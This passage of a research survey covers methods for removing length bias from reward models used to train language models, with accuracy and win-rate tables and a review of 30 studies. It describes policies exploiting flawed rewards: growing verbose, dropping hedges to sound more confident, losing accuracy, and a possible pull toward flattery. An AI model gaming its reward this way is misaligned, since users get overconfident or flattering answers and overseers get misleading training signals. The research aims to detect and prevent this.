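The researchers compared this with ODIN and a fixed length penalty. They trained each reward model on 30,000 of Anthropic's pairs and tested it on 5,000 others. The columns "longer" and "shorter" give accuracy on pairs where people chose the longer or the shorter response.

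| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, all | Longer | Shorter | Gemma-2-9B, all | Longer | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM brought accuracy on the two kinds of pairs closest together and changed overall accuracy by less than a point. These figures imply that its Qwen version scores the longer response higher in about 57 percent of pairs, down from 65 percent with ordinary training. People chose the longer response in 58 percent of pairs.

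The researchers also used each reward model to choose the best of eight responses, and GPT-4 compared the chosen response with the starting model's output. The length-adjusted win rate was 68.3 percent with the ordinary Qwen reward model, 69.2 percent with the fixed penalty, 71.4 percent with ODIN and 72.6 percent with FiMi-RM. The chosen responses averaged 148 tokens with the ordinary model and 125 with FiMi-RM.

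Each batch in FiMi-RM mixes responses to different prompts, so the network can reduce the penalized correlation between length and score across the batch without changing any preference. It can do this by lowering the scores of all responses to prompts that call for long answers. The shift in accuracy between the two kinds of pairs shows that FiMi-RM did more than this, but penalizing the correlation within each prompt would target length bias more directly.

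### A fixed price per token

The simplest correction to a finished reward model subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

corrected reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

If the length penalty λ is 4 points per 100 tokens, a 500-token answer loses 20 points and a 300-token answer loses 12. The longer answer wins only if its score before the penalty was more than 8 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 8 points corresponds to 99.97 percent of people preferring the longer answer. An answer that is longer by 20 tokens, about one sentence, needs a gap of more than 0.8 points, which corresponds to a 69 percent preference.

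The effect of this length penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. At λ = 4, a reward model whose scores for two answers often differ by 15 points would still choose many longer answers, but one whose scores rarely differ by more than 2 points would nearly always choose the shorter answer when the lengths differ by more than 50 tokens. Developers therefore have to choose λ separately for each reward model.

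In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character, so 1,000 extra characters lowered a response's score by one point. They used two reward models, GRM with 2 billion parameters and the larger FsfairX, to pick the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts. They then trained Llama and Gemma policies on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

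In all four combinations of reward model and policy, the penalty raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which GPT-4 Turbo judges, and lowered the unadjusted one. With GRM and the Llama policy, the adjusted rate rose from 37.5 to 44.5 percent and the unadjusted rate fell from 47.5 to 40.2 percent, while answers became 28 percent shorter. The penalty had reversed GRM's tendency to prefer longer responses, which it chose in 55 percent of the training pairs without the penalty and 26 percent with it. Neither win rate is enough to determine whether the policy improved, because that depends on whether the judge's preference for longer answers is a mistake.

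### Subtracting a fitted curve

A fixed price assumes that every extra token has the same effect on the reward. Local regression, which Zeyu Huang and colleagues proposed for this purpose, estimates the effect separately at each length. For a given response, it fits a straight line to the rewards of responses with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight. The height of this line at the response's own length is the estimated effect of length, b(length), and the corrected reward is:

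corrected reward = reward − b(length)

Subtracting the fitted curve requires no training or human labels, but the curve is fitted across responses to different prompts. In the earlier invented example about Peru and refrigerators, a straight line through all four answers rises by 0.44 for every 100 words. Subtracting it lowers the 500-word refrigerator answer by 0.88 relative to the 300-word one, which widens the shorter answer's lead from 0.3 to 1.18. The reward model already penalized length within each prompt, and the correction made that penalty about four times as large.

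Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested local regression on five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average absolute pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the correlations for the four newer models became negative, and three were larger in magnitude than before the correction. On GSM8K, all five within-prompt correlations became positive. In best-of-n sampling, the length-adjusted win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. Judged only by the pooled correlation, the correction would have looked successful in every case.

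### Removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues correct the representation from which the reward model computes its score. They take the hidden state at the last token for verbose correct solutions and for concise correct ones, average each group and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p that separates verbose from concise text. For every new response, they remove the part of its hidden state h that lies along this direction:

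new h = h − α × (p · h) × p

With α = 1, the usual setting, nothing along p remains. If w stands for the final layer's weights, the same correction can be written as a change to them:

new w = w − α × (w · p) × p

The correction lowers the scores of verbose responses when w · p is positive, meaning the reward model favours verbosity, and raises them when w · p is negative, meaning the model penalizes it. A per-token penalty can correct in only one direction unless the developer already knows the direction of the bias and can set the sign of the penalty to match.

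In the GSM8K test with concise and verbose correct solutions, the projection significantly reduced the accuracy gap between them without harming accuracy on the concise ones. Fein and colleagues also used each reward model to select the best of 64 responses. The average absolute within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval prompts and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K. The share of selected GSM8K solutions that were correct rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval improved for four of the five reward models.

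Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The researchers describe this as statistically no worse than the original, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The direction p also depends on the examples used to estimate it. Rewriting a solution to be longer adds context and explanation as well as words, so p may partly represent those additions as well as length. For the AlpacaEval experiment, the researchers estimated a new direction from AlpacaEval responses instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

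### Editing neurons or the final weights

Shinoda and colleagues look throughout the network for individual neurons whose activation varies with response length. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they calculate how strongly each neuron's activation at the last token correlates with the number of characters in the response, then select the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations. They do the same for paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words copied from the prompt. When the reward model scores a new response, the method fixes each selected neuron at its median activation, so the neuron no longer reacts to the response. The method changed 1.7 percent of the neurons in GRM and 0.085 percent in FsfairX.

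The table compares the method against a fixed penalty and against local regression on RM-Bench, where style favours the correct answer in the easy comparisons and the incorrect one in the hard ones.

| Correction | GRM easy | GRM hard | GRM overall | FsfairX easy | FsfairX hard | FsfairX overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
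| Local regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron edit | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Local regression made FsfairX 30 points more accurate on the hard comparisons and 29 points less accurate on the easy ones. In effect, it replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. The neuron edit, which the researchers present as a way to avoid this trade-off, avoided the losses but removed little of the bias. After the edit, FsfairX was still about 40 points more accurate on the easy comparisons than on the hard ones, and it scored the longer response higher in 63 percent of the pairs it labelled for policy training. The DPO results were more favourable. With FsfairX, the edit raised the adjusted and unadjusted win rates of both policies by 2 points, give or take half a point.

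Liu, Miao and colleagues edit only the final weights w, and choose the edit to suit the data. Their method, from September 2026, has three steps:

1. A small encoder turns the difference between two hidden states into a list of numbers, one for each named attribute, such as length, confidence or flattery. Word counts, together with responses rewritten to be longer or shorter, teach it which number should stand for length.
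2. For each attribute, the researchers find the direction C in which hidden states vary along with that number, and reduce the weights along it. They pick the strength λ that changes the rewards most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out pairs within a fixed limit.
3. On a new set of responses, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly they affect the rewards and applies up to four edits. It needs no labels for this step.

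The edit for one attribute is:

new w = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

With λ = 1, this is the same operation as removing a direction from the hidden state. The methods differ in how researchers find the direction and set the strength. Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5 to 60.8 percent on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and from 32.8 to 50.8 percent on a set of Arena votes that favored the less elaborate style.

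A model scores better on both tests whenever its preference for style weakens, no matter how much. Local regression also looks excellent on RM-Bench's hard comparisons when the easy ones are ignored. The limit on lost accuracy offers some protection, but the results from policy training are better evidence. The researchers trained two policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the quality of the answers from 1 to 10.

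| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 291 |

The edited reward model prevented most or all of the growth in response length, and judged quality was higher for one policy and unchanged for the other.

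### What a correction should aim for

Many of these methods aim for zero correlation between length and reward, but even a perfect reward model can give rewards that correlate with length. Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to a problem, four correct and four incorrect, and the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. Three of the correct solutions are long because they show every step, and one of the incorrect ones is also long. The average reward is then 0.75 for long solutions and 0.25 for short ones. A developer could make the correlation zero by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for every long solution, but this would also reduce the gap between a long correct solution and a short incorrect one from 1 to 0.5.

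Zhao and colleagues treat it as a sign of success when a reward model is equally accurate on pairs won by the longer response and pairs won by the shorter one. This target is also questionable, because a model that has learned a justified preference for longer responses should be more accurate on pairs that the longer response won.

Fein and colleagues set a narrower goal, that length should not affect the reward when two answers are equally correct. The reward model can then still score a longer answer higher for its content. This goal is hard to check for advice or essays, because nobody can lengthen the text and be sure that its quality stayed the same. The right length also varies with the request. Yuyan Bu and colleagues observed that earlier corrections often go too far, and in 2025 they proposed a method that first analyses the prompt and then adjusts the reward accordingly.

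### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

A correction can reduce the bias it targets and still make the policy worse in another respect. Lamparth and colleagues call one form of this "reward bias substitution". Unwanted features of a response, such as length and overconfidence, tend to be correlated with one another and with quality. If a developer reduces the reward for one of them, training can push the policy towards another.

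To test this, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and did four runs of 600 steps for each penalty. The table gives the results for 0 and 8 points.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
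| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

The third row is the probability that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and the policy's tendency to give in when a user disagrees did not change beyond the margin of error. Without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their levels before training, so the decline was caused by the penalty rather than by reinforcement learning alone.

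Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to how reward models score hedging. A phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" adds tokens and already lowers the reward model's score, so a policy that drops it reduces the length penalty and also scores higher. Fein and colleagues found that adding such a phrase to the correct answer lowered reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average.

This could account for the rise in confidence, but it doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because confidence rose by only 4 points while the share of correct answers fell by more than a quarter. The policy may also have left out reasoning or background that helped it reach the right answer. Comparing it with a policy that learned to be brief in some other way would help to separate these causes. The penalty was also large, and there was little bias for it to remove, because this reward model's scores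 were only weakly correlated with length within prompts. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, so it shows that a length penalty can do this kind of damage, but not how often milder corrections do.

Shinoda and colleagues saw a trivial case of the same pattern. When GRM labelled the training pairs for a Gemma policy, the fixed penalty shortened the answers but raised the average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66. The number did not rise when FsfairX labelled the pairs.

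A length penalty might also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts by Reddit users whom others had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. A reward for brevity could therefore favour such responses, although it did not noticeably do so in the GRPO runs.

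### Why a fixed set of responses cannot reveal the problem

Most tests of a corrected reward model use responses that someone collected beforehand. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can reliably separate a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. They classify corrections by how the policy changes:

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
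|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The proof uses a simple model in which every response has a length, a confidence and a quality, each on a standard scale. The flawed reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from the sum. The three are uncorrelated in the test set but may be correlated in the policy's own responses. If they are, rewarding length also raises any trait that is positively correlated with it, and the correction removes this effect. When the penalty strength β is 1, the correction changes the average quality of the trained policy's responses by minus the correlation between length and quality, and their average confidence by minus the correlation between length and confidence.

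| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Success |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Contaminated success |
| Slightly above 0 | 0.5 | Slightly below 0 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are identical. Only the starting policy differs. Oddly, the classification counts any change in another unwanted feature as substitution, even one that a developer might welcome, such as the fall in confidence in the second and third rows.

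The argument holds only if the test responses differ from what the starting policy writes. If the test responses come from that policy and the developer knows β, weighting each response by exp(reward/β) estimates how the trained policy will behave. The estimate is poor when training leads the policy to responses it rarely produced before, because the test set contains few of them.

### The survey and the evidence it calls for

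Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and concluded that none reported enough to establish success as they define it. For five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Two of those five are local regression and the projection of Fein and colleagues. Their declines appeared in the new tests, though the projection still improved results for four of five reward models. Another 12 works measured an improvement in the policy's responses but did not report the effect on a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in policy quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained policy's answers sounded. Many of the methods may work well, but the evidence needed to establish this is missing.

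The researchers ask for the following evidence:

- Developers should use the reward model before and after the correction, in best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run, and compare the quality of the resulting responses.
- They should measure at least length, stated confidence and flattery in those responses.
- They should report how much the correction changed the spread of the rewards, which affects the policy but not tests based on ranking.
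- They should repeat the comparison with at least two starting policies from different model families.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that comparing the two policies is enough to classify a correction. This follows almost directly from their definitions, since the comparison measures the same quantities that define the categories. In practice, it is hard to measure true quality on open-ended requests, where a judge may share the reward model's biases, and to know which features to track. The researchers accept that a clean result rules out substitution only among the measured features.

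The policy training by Liu, Miao and colleagues meets several of these requirements. It covers policies from two model families and reports length, unnecessary verbosity, flattery and judged quality. Both policies flattered less after training than before. The comparison doesn't include stated confidence or accuracy on factual questions, the two measures that got worse under the length penalty.
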